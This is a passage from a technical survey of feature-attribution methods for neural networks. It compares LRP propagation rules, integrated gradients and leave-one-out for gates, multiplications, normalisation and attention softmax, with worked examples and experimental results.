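To compare depths, she enlarged each map to the size of the image and ignored the signs. She then removed pixels, starting with those the map ranked least important, until the network changed its answer. With a good map, she should be able to remove much of the image before the answer changes. As a control, she repeated the test using maps made for other images. These maps have a similar texture but mark the wrong places.

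In VGG-16, activation maps did better than bias maps at every depth, but the activation map at the input did worse than the plain gradient. Averaging the activation maps from every depth except the input worked best. In ResNet-50, averaging only the maps from the top two layers worked best, and adding lower layers made the result slightly worse. A map from the top of ResNet-50 allowed about 10% more of the image to be removed than the control maps did, compared with about 2% more for the plain gradient.

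So decompositions that add up to the same score can differ greatly in how well they identify the pixels that matter. The best maps in this test did not add up to the score, because they are averages of rescaled absolute values.

Grabska-Barwińska also tested whether a complete decomposition helps. She retrained ResNet-50 while gradually reducing its biases to zero, which preserved more than 99% of its performance. The activation terms at every depth then added up to the full score without any bias terms. This improved the signed maps at most depths, but not in the top two layers, which were already the best. She concluded that completeness is not essential for a useful explanation. But her test measures how well a map ranks regions, and someone who wants to know how many points of the score came from a region still needs the terms to add up.

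### Integrated gradients, one block at a time

The result of integrated gradients depends on how we divide the network if we apply the method to one block at a time and pass the results down, but not if we apply it to the whole network at once.

Take $y = x_1^2x_2$ at $(2,3)$, where the output is 12, with a baseline of zero. Along the straight line from the baseline, the inputs are $2t$ and $3t$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The shares are

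$$2\int_0^1 2(2t)(3t)\,dt = 8, \qquad 3\int_0^1 (2t)^2\,dt = 4 .$$

Now make the square a separate block, $h=x_1^2$, so that the block above it computes $y=h\,x_2$ at $(4,3)$. The shares of $h$ and $x_2$ are

$$4\int_0^1 3t\,dt = 6, \qquad 3\int_0^1 4t\,dt = 6 .$$

The lower block has only one input, so $x_1$ receives all of $h$'s share and the result is $(6,6)$. Both versions add up to 12, but splitting off the square moves 2 from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

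The two calculations follow different paths. When $x_1$ rises steadily from 0 to 2, its square follows the curve $4t^2$. The blockwise calculation replaces this curve with a straight line, $4t$. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) avoid this with *conductance*, which measures how much of the integrated-gradients score flows through each hidden neuron. It uses the chain rule and keeps the path that the original inputs produce. Here $h$ gets $\int_0^1 3t\cdot 8t\,dt = 8$ and $x_2$ gets $\int_0^1 4t^2\cdot 3\,dt = 4$, the same shares as without the split.

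*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) describes the same idea geometrically, with the earlier layers turning the path between the inputs into a curve through the hidden layer. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, add that a hidden neuron's activation can rise and then fall along this curve, even though each input feature moves in only one direction.

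If the lower block is linear or affine, a straight path through the inputs stays straight in the hidden layer. Splitting the network after this block then leaves the shares unchanged, as long as the hidden baseline is the block's output for the original baseline. Merging batch normalisation into a convolution therefore doesn't change the result of blockwise integrated gradients, although it can change the result of the positive-only rule.

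A ReLU can bend the path through the hidden layer. In the network $g$ above, with a baseline of zero, the neuron for $x_1$ stays at 0 for the first third of the path and then rises to 2. Following that path gives $(1.5,-0.5)$, the ordinary integrated-gradients result. A straight line from 0 to 2 gives $(2,-1)$, the DeepLIFT result. The two results differ because the methods use different hidden-layer paths.

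Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, measured a gap of this kind in BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer. Each layer contains an attention module, which combines information from different tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. They applied integrated gradients to each module, multiplied the shares along each route through the layer, and compared the result with integrated gradients applied to the whole layer.

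Integrated gradients explains a single number, but a module outputs many, so they used it to explain how far the output vector had moved from its value at the baseline. They scaled the shares to add up to 1 and averaged the distance between the modular and whole-layer shares over 1,700 sentences. A distance of zero would mean the split made no difference.

The smallest average distance, 0.214, came from a baseline in which every token starts as a copy of the token being explained. Moving about 15% of the total from one token to another would produce a distance of that size. With a baseline of zero for the whole layer, the smallest distance was 0.769. A third baseline, which adds an estimate of the explained token's own share, gave 0.784. Suzuki and colleagues warn against ranking these three figures, because changing the whole-layer baseline also changes the shares being compared and their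 scale. Among results with the same whole-layer baseline, the baseline for attention mattered much more than the baseline for the MLP. Switching between the two best MLP baselines changed the distance by at most about 0.001.

These distances probably include more than the effect of straightening the path. In the MLP step, Suzuki and colleagues hold the skip connection at its actual value, so their modular calculation leaves out what a token passes directly to its own next version, which the whole-layer calculation includes. The baseline with the smallest distance also sets the explained token's own share to zero in both calculations, so they must agree on that token. The experiment shows that module-level and layer-level explanations differ in BERT-base, but not how much of the difference comes from dividing the layer into modules.

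For some questions, a coarser decomposition only adds together the scores of neighbouring parts. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) examines at which layer a language model arrives at its next token. It computes the token's probability from the hidden state at each chosen layer, and scores each layer by the change since the previous chosen one. In one answer by a small Llama model, layer 13 received 0.753 of the probability of the word "is" and layer 14 received 0.188. If we left out layer 13, layer 14 would receive the sum, 0.941, and the other layers' scores would not change. A reader could still wrongly conclude that layer 14 alone contributed nearly all of the probability.

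### Different rules for different groups of layers

People who use LRP on image networks often divide the layers into groups and give each group its own rule. A common recipe combines the LRP-epsilon and alpha-beta rules, as in the mixture that separated the dog from the cat on VGG-16, and usually adds the flat rule or box rule at the input. Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to test this recipe numerically, in 2019.

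They measured what fraction of the positive relevance fell inside the box marking the labelled object, then multiplied it by the ratio of the image's area to the box's area, so that finding a small object counted for more. A uniform heatmap scores 1. They tested CaffeNet on about 15,000 image-category pairs from PASCAL VOC 2007, and VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. As a check, they covered either the object or its background with average colours. Covering the object lowered the network's score more.

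| Rules | PASCAL VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, alpha-2-beta-1 in the convolutions, flat at the input | 2.716 | 1.902 |
| Mixed, alpha-2-beta-1 in the convolutions | 2.475 | 1.797 |
| Mixed, positive-only in the convolutions, flat at the input | 2.598 | 1.704 |
| Mixed, positive-only in the convolutions | 2.664 | 1.704 |
| LRP-0 everywhere | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| Alpha-2-beta-1 everywhere | 1.843 | 1.702 |
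| Positive-only everywhere | 1.486 | 1.609 |

(The original ImageNet results list "alpha-2-beta-1 everywhere" twice, with scores of 1.797 and 1.702. The higher one is probably the mixed version, which is otherwise missing.)

Mixing rules clearly helped on PASCAL VOC, where photographs often contain several kinds of object. On ImageNet the advantage was smaller, and it nearly disappeared without the adjustment for object size. The best mixture then placed 71.4% of the positive relevance inside the box, compared with 70.6% for alpha-2-beta-1 used throughout the network.

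These results compare rules and give almost no evidence about cuts, because every configuration used the same layers and neither network contains batch normalisation to merge. The closest test of a cut is the flat rule at the input, which works like a cut-off just above the pixels. On PASCAL VOC, it raised the score by about 10% with alpha-2-beta-1 in the convolutions and lowered it by about 2% with the positive-only rule. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also showed heatmaps with the flat rule in the three lowest convolutional layers, and in all the convolutional and pooling layers. The highlighted area grew from the cat's fur pattern to the general region of the cat, but they did not score these deeper cut-offs.

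Mixing rules is still common practice. Sarpong and Commey describe the resulting heatmaps as more faithful to the model than those from any single rule. *EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary search to tune LRP on VGG-16 with 64 images. Letting the search choose the type of rule for each layer did not consistently beat using one type everywhere and tuning its parameter for each layer.

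That may reflect the difficulty of the search more than the quality of mixed rules, since Zhang and colleagues say the mixtures were computationally demanding and hard to tune. Their faithfulness scores are also hard to interpret, because they define the measure as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but report 1.46 for the tuned alpha-beta rule. Like Kohlbrenner and colleagues, they kept the division into layers fixed, whereas the gamma search on VGG-13 varied both the rules and the cut.

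## How should relevance be split when two signals are multiplied?

The weights in a weighted sum stay the same for every input, but some layers multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. A gate, for example, multiplies a signal by a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the signal passes through. Attention layers and the gated layers in many current language models also multiply signals.

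A product $y = ab$ is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, but not in both together, because doubling both factors quadruples the output. At $a=2$ and $b=3$ the output is 6. Setting either factor to zero removes all of it, so leave-one-out gives 6 to each. Gradient times input also gives 6 to each, because the slope with respect to one factor is the other factor. Under either method, the two scores add up to 12. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "spurious doubling of relevance". To make the shares add up to 6, we have to hold one factor fixed or divide the relevance between the two.

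### Four rules for a gate

The problem first came up with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one step at a time and store what they have read in memory cells. At step $t$, the content of a cell is

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,z_t .$$

Here $z_t$ is the new signal, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays. An output gate scales what leaves the cell. Each gate is a sigmoid of its own weighted sum of the current input and the cells' outputs from the previous step.

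Arras, Osman and colleagues compared four rules for splitting relevance between two multiplied signals in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019). Suppose the gate is 0.8, the signal is −0.5 and the relevance to share is 1.

| Rule | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 1 |
| Half each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proportional to the values | 2.67 | −1.67 |
| Proportional to the absolute values | 0.62 | 0.38 |

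The two proportional rules use a formula for weighted sums, although the network never adds the gate to the signal. If the gate were 0.5, the plain proportional rule would divide by zero. The shares also depend on the scale of the factors. Halving the gate and doubling the signal leaves the product at −0.4, but the absolute-value rule then gives the gate 0.29 instead of 0.62. The shares under the other two rules would not change.

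Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give two reasons for signal-take-all. First, the LSTM's designers meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. Second, deep Taylor decomposition expands a neuron around a root point, where its output is zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the product is zero only where the signal is zero. At such a point, changing the gate doesn't change the product, so the gate's term in the expansion is zero.

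The signal's term is only approximate because a standard LSTM passes the signal through tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. If the signal's weighted sum is 2, tanh returns 0.96, but the expansion around zero gives 2. The term is exact if a ReLU replaces tanh or if there is no activation.

Signal-take-all can also result from decomposing the network differently. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) treats the output gate as part of the activation function. The step is then a weighted sum followed by a function of that sum, so the ordinary LRP rule applies without a special rule for products.

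### When the gate carries information

Arras, Osman and colleagues tested the four rules on tasks with known answers. They trained 50 small LSTMs to add two numbers from a longer sequence and another 50 to subtract them, each with a single memory cell. A good explanation should give the two numbers relevance that rises and falls with their values, with the opposite sign for a subtracted number. The rest of the sequence should get no relevance.

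| Method | Addition: correlation with the two numbers | Addition: relevance on them | Subtraction: correlation with the two numbers | Subtraction: relevance on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 and −0.99 | 99% |
| Half each | 0.29 and 0.51 | 54% | 0.08 and −0.29 | 42% |
| Absolute values | 0.07 and 0.12 | 18% | 0.01 and −0.23 | 15% |
| Proportional | 0.01 and 0.10 | 18% | 0.03 and −0.08 | 15% |
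| Gradient times input | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | 0.98 and −0.99 | 98% |

The formula for the memory cell suggests why halving did so badly. Relevance has to pass through ten forget-gate products to reach a number from ten steps ago. Under signal-take-all, the number receives relevance in proportion to what it left in the cell. Halving sends half of the relevance to the gate at every step, so the number directly receives less than a thousandth of what it would under signal-take-all. The rest goes to the gates, and through them to numbers that do not affect the answer.

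The ranking was similar on real text. Arras, Osman and colleagues removed up to three words, starting with the most relevant, from each movie-review sentence that an LSTM had classified correctly. They scaled the loss of accuracy so that random removal scored 0 and removal guided by leave-one-out scored 100. Signal-take-all scored 97, gradient times input 66, the proportional rule 15, the absolute-value rule −1 and halving −3. An earlier comparison, *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), also gave gates no relevance, citing 2017 evidence that LRP works poorly on LSTMs when gates take part in the backward pass.

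But signal-take-all did worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTMs had more memory cells. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues suspect that these networks also used their gates to store the numbers. They show a clearer failure in a game where an agent moves along a line and collects coins. Coins count only after the agent has picked up a moneybag, and the reward comes at the end. The researchers trained a modified LSTM, with no forget or output gates, to predict the reward. It learned to store the moneybag event and use it to open the input gate of a coin counter.

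Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag, even though the coins were worth nothing without it. Halving and the proportional rule both gave relevance to the moneybag and the moves that led to it. A small amount of relevance stayed in the memory cell. So the best rule depends on what the network has learned to do with its gates, which you can't tell from their name and position in the network.

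### Gates in newer networks

EfficientNet, one of the image classifiers in the merging experiments, has gates in its squeeze-and-excitation blocks. Such a block averages each channel over the whole image, passes the averages through two small layers, and multiplies each channel by the resulting gate value, a number between 0 and 1. Pahde and colleagues used signal-take-all for these gates in all their EfficientNet results, so the heatmaps show where a channel was active but not what in the image opened its gate. Holding the denominator fixed in local renormalisation has the same drawback.

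Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, contains several kinds of product. Like an LSTM, it carries a state from one step to the next:

$$h_t = A_t\,h_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t .$$

The model computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the input, so each term they appear in is a product of two signals. The model then multiplies $y_t$ by a gate that has passed through a SiLU activation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold $A_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$ and the sigmoid inside each SiLU fixed, but split relevance equally between $y_t$ and the gate. This avoids the main problem with halving in LSTMs, because relevance is not halved at every time step.

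They could have held the gate fixed, but they prefer halving because it preserves the direction of the gradient, so the two factors keep the same relative scores as under gradient times input. They also report that halving performed better in a direct comparison. The choice matters because the gate depends only on the current position, while $y_t$ also contains information from earlier ones. Holding the gate fixed sends all the relevance into the state, while halving keeps half for the current position's own representation.

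Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say that their rule also suits the gates in other recent models. Llama models, for instance, multiply two signals in every MLP, one of which has passed through SiLU. The argument that gates only control the flow is weaker here, because SiLU's output has no upper limit and both factors are learned from the same token. Because the factors share a token, the choice of rule also matters less at this layer. If the surrounding rules conserve relevance, the token receives the same total either way, and the choice changes only how that total is divided among the numbers that represent the token.

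Attention multiplies signals at two points. For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score, turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, then multiplies the values by these weights and adds them up. CP-LRP holds the weights fixed. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the signal-take-all rule, with the value as the signal. The queries and keys then get no relevance through the weights, even though they determine which tokens the model attends to. According to *AttnLRP* (2024), the standard LRP rules do not adequately cover this kind of multiplication. Its method gives half the relevance to the values and half to the weights, and later splits the relevance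 that reaches the scores equally between queries and keys.

### Three factors

A weakness of halving is that, with three or more factors, the split depends on how the network groups the multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the function $y = x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, halving gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, and halving that product's share gives 6 each to $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each, even though the output and the slopes are the same.

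| Method | $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | One three-way part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | (6, 6, 12) | (12, 6, 6) | (8, 8, 8) | 24 |
| Proportional to the values | (5.76, 8.64, 9.60) | (3.43, 8.82, 11.76) | (5.33, 8, 10.67) | 24 |
| Signal-take-all, with $x_1$ as the signal | (24, 0, 0) | (24, 0, 0) | (24, 0, 0) | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (8, 8, 8) | (8, 8, 8) | (8, 8, 8) | 24 |
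| Gradient times input | (24, 24, 24) | (24, 24, 24) | (24, 24, 24) | 72 |

Gradient times input again matches leave-one-out, but its scores now add up to three times the output. Signal-take-all does not depend on the grouping, but it requires choosing one factor as the signal, and there is no reason in this function to choose $x_1$ over the others.

Treating the multiplication as one three-way part gives each factor 8, the same as integrated gradients from zero. The Shapley-Shubik method also gives 8, because the output stays at zero until the last factor is added, and each factor is last in a third of the orders. Either two-step network could give the same shares if we divided relevance in proportion to the number of original factors on each side. In $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the pair would get two thirds and $x_3$ one third. However, a rule applied to one multiplication at a time, without information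 about the rest of the network, does not have this count.

A way of computing LRP that Arras, Puri and colleagues describe shows what halving does in a larger network. The software treats half of each product as a constant and then computes gradient times input as usual:

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\,ab + \big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,ab\big]_{\text{constant}} .$$

The output is unchanged, but every gradient that passes through the product is halved. If the other layers follow LRP-0, the relevance arriving along a path is that path's gradient-times-input value, halved once for each product on the path. In $(x_1x_2)x_3$, one product lies above $x_3$ and two lie above $x_1$, so $x_3$ receives 24/2 and $x_1$ receives 24/4. Regrouping can change the heatmap only if it changes the number of products on some path.

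### The same attention layer in two orders

You et al. tested this on trained networks with *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax. The layer stacks the queries, keys and values in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ and computes $QK^\top V$, where $K^\top$ is $K$ with its rows and columns exchanged. A programmer can write this as $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$, because matrix multiplication gives the same result with either grouping.

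The second order is more practical because it needs fewer multiplications. You et al. shrank MNIST digits to 14×14 pixels and fed them in as sequences of 196 pixels, each represented by 32 numbers. For these sequences, the first order builds an intermediate 196×196 matrix, while the second builds a 32×32 matrix and takes about a sixth of the multiplications.

In $(QK^\top)V$, relevance passes through one product to reach the values and two to reach the queries and keys. If each product splits relevance equally between its two factors, the values get half and the queries and keys get a quarter each. In $Q(K^\top V)$, the queries get half and the keys and values get a quarter each. Changing the order therefore moves a quarter of the relevance from the values, which come from the pixels a position attends to, to the queries, which come from the pixel at that position.

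You et al. built one network for each order. Each had three learned layers to produce $Q$, $K$ and $V$, then the two multiplications and a linear output layer. The networks shared weights, so they computed the same function, and they reached 85% accuracy after five rounds of training. You et al. explained the predicted digit's score with AttnLRP, integrated gradients and leave-one-out (setting one pixel at a time to zero). They measured the correlation between heatmaps for each image, then averaged over the images.

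| Method | Correlation between the two networks' heatmaps | Correlation with leave-one-out, for each network |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.0 | −0.37 and −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

The two AttnLRP heatmaps are similar but far from interchangeable. Their correlation is 0.79, so one accounts for about 62% of the variation in the other, even though the networks differ only in the order of two multiplications. Neither heatmap agreed with leave-one-out, so the test is no reason to prefer one order of multiplication. Integrated gradients gave both networks the same heatmap, but that heatmap tended to rank pixels in the opposite order to leave-one-out.

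The experiment does well to isolate the effect of regrouping, but it uses only one small network and one dataset. The network's 85% accuracy is also low for MNIST, and a better-trained network might give a different correlation.

A standard transformer does not allow the same direct test, because the softmax sits between the two multiplications. Each attention weight depends on all the scores in its row, so the network has to compute $QK^\top$ before it can apply the softmax and multiply by $V$. Multiplying $K^\top$ by $V$ first would leave no scores to turn into weights. Removing the softmax would change the function the network computes, so a different heatmap would not be surprising.

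Other regroupings are still possible. For example, a programmer could merge the query and key weight matrices in a simple attention layer without biases. This merge doesn't change the number of products on each path, so halving combined with LRP-0 gives the same shares as before.

You et al. suspect that standard attention also violates implementation invariance, but their evidence comes from comparing propagation rules on a single network, BERT, rather than from comparing two equivalent networks. They suggest treating a larger block of the attention layer as one part, much as merging does for batch normalisation, but have not yet developed a rule for doing so.

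## What should be held fixed in a transformer's normalisation and softmax?

Like the linear-attention networks above, a standard transformer multiplies signals, but it also divides them by numbers that depend on the input. Normalisation layers divide the numbers that represent a token by a measure of their size or spread. The softmax in each attention layer divides by a sum over all the tokens the layer can attend to. A propagation method can hold each denominator fixed, as if it were a weight, or pass relevance through it.

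Researchers largely agree that normalisation denominators should stay fixed, because relevance disappears otherwise. They disagree about what to hold fixed in the softmax, and the tests so far have not settled the question.

### Normalisation cancels relevance

Layer normalisation takes the $N$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that represent one token and computes

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x)+\epsilon}},$$

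usually followed by a learned scale and shift. Llama models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square. Unlike batch normalisation, both versions compute new statistics for every token even after training, so the division stays non-linear and cannot merge into a neighbouring layer.

A function of two inputs shows the problem. Apart from a constant factor, $f = x_1/\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$ is RMSNorm for a token with two numbers. At $(3, 4)$ the denominator is 5 and the output is 0.6. If we hold the denominator at 5, the function is $x_1/5$ and the scores are $(0.6, 0)$. If we also differentiate the denominator, the slopes are

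$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = \frac{x_2^2}{(x_1^2+x_2^2)^{3/2}} = 0.128, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = \frac{-x_1x_2}{(x_1^2+x_2^2)^{3/2}} = -0.096,$$

and multiplying them by the inputs gives $(0.384, -0.384)$. These scores sum to zero, and they would do so at any other input too. The sum of gradient times input measures how fast the output changes when all the inputs grow in proportion, and here such growth changes nothing.

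| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator held fixed | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gradient times input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3.31 | −2.71 | 0.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

Integrated gradients needs a small constant under the square root here (0.00001 in the table), because the function is undefined at zero. The scores add up correctly, but they grow without limit as the constant shrinks, because the slopes near the baseline become enormous. Implementation invariance does not prevent this problem, which comes from a poor choice of baseline.

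Holding the denominator fixed also has a drawback, as it did with local renormalisation. The second input gets a score of zero, although removing it would raise the output from 0.6 to 1.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the general result for gradient times input. Leaving aside the learned scale and shift, the relevance that passes through layer normalisation is

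$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\text{Var}(x)}\sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the relevance remains. How much this damages the heatmap depends on where the normalisation is. Many networks put it inside the branch that a skip connection bypasses, so the skip connection keeps its relevance while the branch loses nearly all of its relevance. BERT normalises after adding the branch and the skip connection together, so all the relevance has to pass through the normalisation.

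### The fixed denominator in practice

Ali and colleagues therefore hold the denominator fixed when they compute the explanation. Subtracting the mean is already a weighted sum, so the whole layer becomes linear for the given input. For a token with the numbers 3 and 5, the second centred value is $5 - 4 = 1$. The 5 contributes 2.5 to this value and the 3 contributes −1.5. Some later methods instead use an identity rule, which passes each output's relevance straight to the matching input. Both rules preserve the token's total relevance but divide it differently among the token's numbers.

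In code, as with the halving rule, it is enough to mark the denominator as a constant and compute gradient times input.

Ali and colleagues tested this rule alongside a second rule that fixes the attention weights. They started from a sentence of placeholder tokens, restored the real tokens in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct category's probability. On SST-2, a set of sentences from movie reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847. Fixing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, fixing only the denominators raised it to 0.907, and fixing both raised it to 0.908. The denominator rule alone beat the attention rule alone on all nine datasets, which also included molecules and handwritten digits. On two of them, the attention rule alone scored slightly worse than gradient times input.

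The attention rule helped more in a second test, which removed the least relevant tokens first and measured the squared change in the output. On SST-2 this change, where smaller is better, fell from 2.10 to 1.78 with fixed denominators and to 1.56 with both rules. So the two rules complement each other, but the success of the 2022 method is much stronger evidence for fixing the denominators than for fixing the attention weights. The method's implementation was also incomplete. According to Arras and colleagues, early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and did not carry relevance properly through the MLP activations.

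A missing normalisation rule can easily go unnoticed, because a heatmap can highlight the right object even when its relevance values do not add up to the score. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extended AttnLRP to five image transformers that shrink the image in stages, but at first added no rules for their extra layers. Without those rules, the software falls back on plain gradients in the extra layers, including their normalisations. The relevance reaching the input summed to zero on four of the networks and to 3.08 times the score on the fifth. The pixel with the highest relevance still fell on the labelled object in 80% to 93% of the images on those four networks, and in 98% on the fifth.

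When every normalisation layer had a rule, the totals for the same networks ranged from 0.13 to 0.77 of the score. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mostly to the gamma rule in the layers nearest the pixels, and added an automatic check for normalisation layers that lack a rule.

### One attention head under two methods

Consider one attention head and a single attending token. If $z_1, z_2, \dots$ are its scores for the tokens it can attend to, and $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are their values, the attention weights and the output are

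$$a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i .$$

CP-LRP, Ali and colleagues' method, holds the attention weights $a_i$ fixed, so each value receives relevance in proportion to $a_i v_i$ and the queries and keys receive none. The attending token can still receive relevance through the skip connection, or through its own value if it attends to itself.

AttnLRP applies the halving rule to both matrix products in the attention layer, and it passes the half of the relevance assigned to the attention weights back through the softmax to the scores. It treats normalisation essentially as CP-LRP does, so the two methods differ mainly in the attention layer.

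The softmax rule comes from a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual scores. Increasing one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others, and the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial z_i} = a_j(\delta_{ij} - a_i),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Each weight $a_j$ has relevance $R_j$ to pass on. Multiplying the slopes by $z_i$ and by the relevance per unit of output, $R_j/a_j$, and adding up over $j$ gives

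$$R(z_i) = \sum_j z_i\,a_j(\delta_{ij}-a_i)\,\frac{R_j}{a_j} = z_i\Big(R_i - a_i\sum_j R_j\Big).$$

A score therefore gets positive relevance if it is positive and its weight received more than its proportional share of the relevance. For this layer, the rule is the same as gradient times input, as Arras and colleagues also prove.

Suppose a token attends to two others with scores of 2 and 1 and scalar values of 4 and 1. The attention weights are 0.731 and 0.269, so the output is $2.924 + 0.269 = 3.193$. This is also the total relevance to distribute. Under AttnLRP, the two weights receive 1.462 and 0.134. The softmax rule turns these into 0.590 for the first score and −0.295 for the second, and half of each goes to the corresponding key.

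| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| First token, through its value | 2.924 | 1.462 |
| First token, through its key | 0 | 0.295 |
| Second token, through its value | 0.269 | 0.134 |
| Second token, through its key | 0 | −0.147 |
| Attending token, through its query | 0 | 0.147 |
| Absorbed by the softmax | 0 | 1.302 |
| Total | 3.193 | 3.193 |

If we masked the second token, all the attention would go to the first and the output would rise to 4, so leave-one-out gives the second token −0.807. CP-LRP gives it a positive score because it counts what the token contributes but not the attention it takes from the first. AttnLRP gives it −0.013, which has the right sign but is much smaller in magnitude.

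Plain gradient times input would assign 4.373 in total. The excess of 1.180 is twice the covariance between scores and values under the attention weights. Ali and colleagues derived this term to show that attention heads also break conservation, so a head can count for too much or too little in the heatmap.

### What each side objects to

*AttnLRP* criticises CP-LRP for excluding the softmax instead of finding a rule for it. In a task such as looking up a name mentioned earlier, the main difficulty may be finding the right token, which the head then only has to copy. CP-LRP explains the copying but not how the head finds the token. It also assigns no relevance to the neurons that make up the queries and keys, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to explain the role of a model's internal neurons as well as its input.

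*AttnLRP* treats the large share of relevance absorbed by the softmax as the share of a bias, although it looks like a failure of conservation. When all the scores are zero, the softmax still outputs $1/N$ for each of $N$ tokens. This output comes from no score, so a linear stand-in should have a constant term. RMSNorm and matrix multiplication output zero when their inputs are zero, and for these the paper accepts that a stand-in without a constant is preferable. Some earlier versions of LRP assigned the softmax constant's share to the scores, which could make the relevances numerically unstable.

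You et al. argue that linearising the softmax misallocates relevance, for two reasons. The first is that equal scores produce uniform attention, which reflects a default rather than evidence from the input, yet LRP spreads relevance over it. This objection does not fit the softmax rule well, because the rule multiplies by the score and so gives no relevance to scores of zero. The relevance they describe would mostly travel through the values, which CP-LRP relies on even more.

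Their second, stronger reason is that a slope describes a small change in a score, while removing a token is equivalent to lowering its score to minus infinity. When several scores are large and similar, the slopes can be of little use for predicting the effect of removing one of the tokens.

The formula can also give different relevances when the output is the same. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so raising both scores in the example by 10 leaves the weights and output unchanged, but the scores' relevances go from 0.590 and −0.295 to 3.54 and −3.24. If the extra 10 comes from a bias in the layer that computes the keys, and biases keep their share of the relevance, the change goes to that bias and the tokens' relevances stay the same. If it comes from something the tokens' representations have in common, the tokens receive large relevances of opposite sign.

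### The BERT experiment

You et al. compared the two methods on BERT-base models trained to classify the sentiment of movie reviews, using single sentences from the SST dataset and full reviews from IMDB. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted category's score, and correlated these changes with each method's relevances.

They also ran a deletion test, removing tokens in order of relevance and averaging the model's output along the way. The output should fall quickly if the most relevant tokens go first and stay high if the least relevant go first, so the gap between the two averages should be large.

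| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

(Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network.)

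CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did on SST, and about equally well on IMDB. AttnLRP did better in the deletion test on SST, and CP-LRP did better on IMDB. Even on SST, AttnLRP was better at finding the most relevant tokens, but CP-LRP was better at finding the least relevant ones.

Leave-one-out itself had a smaller deletion gap than either LRP method on both datasets, and on IMDB its gap was less than half of theirs. A long review usually expresses the same opinion several times, so masking one word changes the prediction little, while removing many words changes it a lot. The IMDB deletion test also removed tokens in blocks of 16. A method that correlates highly with leave-one-out therefore predicts the effect of removing single tokens, but not necessarily the effect of removing many.

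You et al. then switched from AttnLRP to fixed attention in only some of the layers. On SST, changing layer 10 alone raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest gain from any single layer. Changing layers 7 to 12 raised it to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from changing all twelve. They concluded that softmax propagation does the most harm in the middle and later layers.

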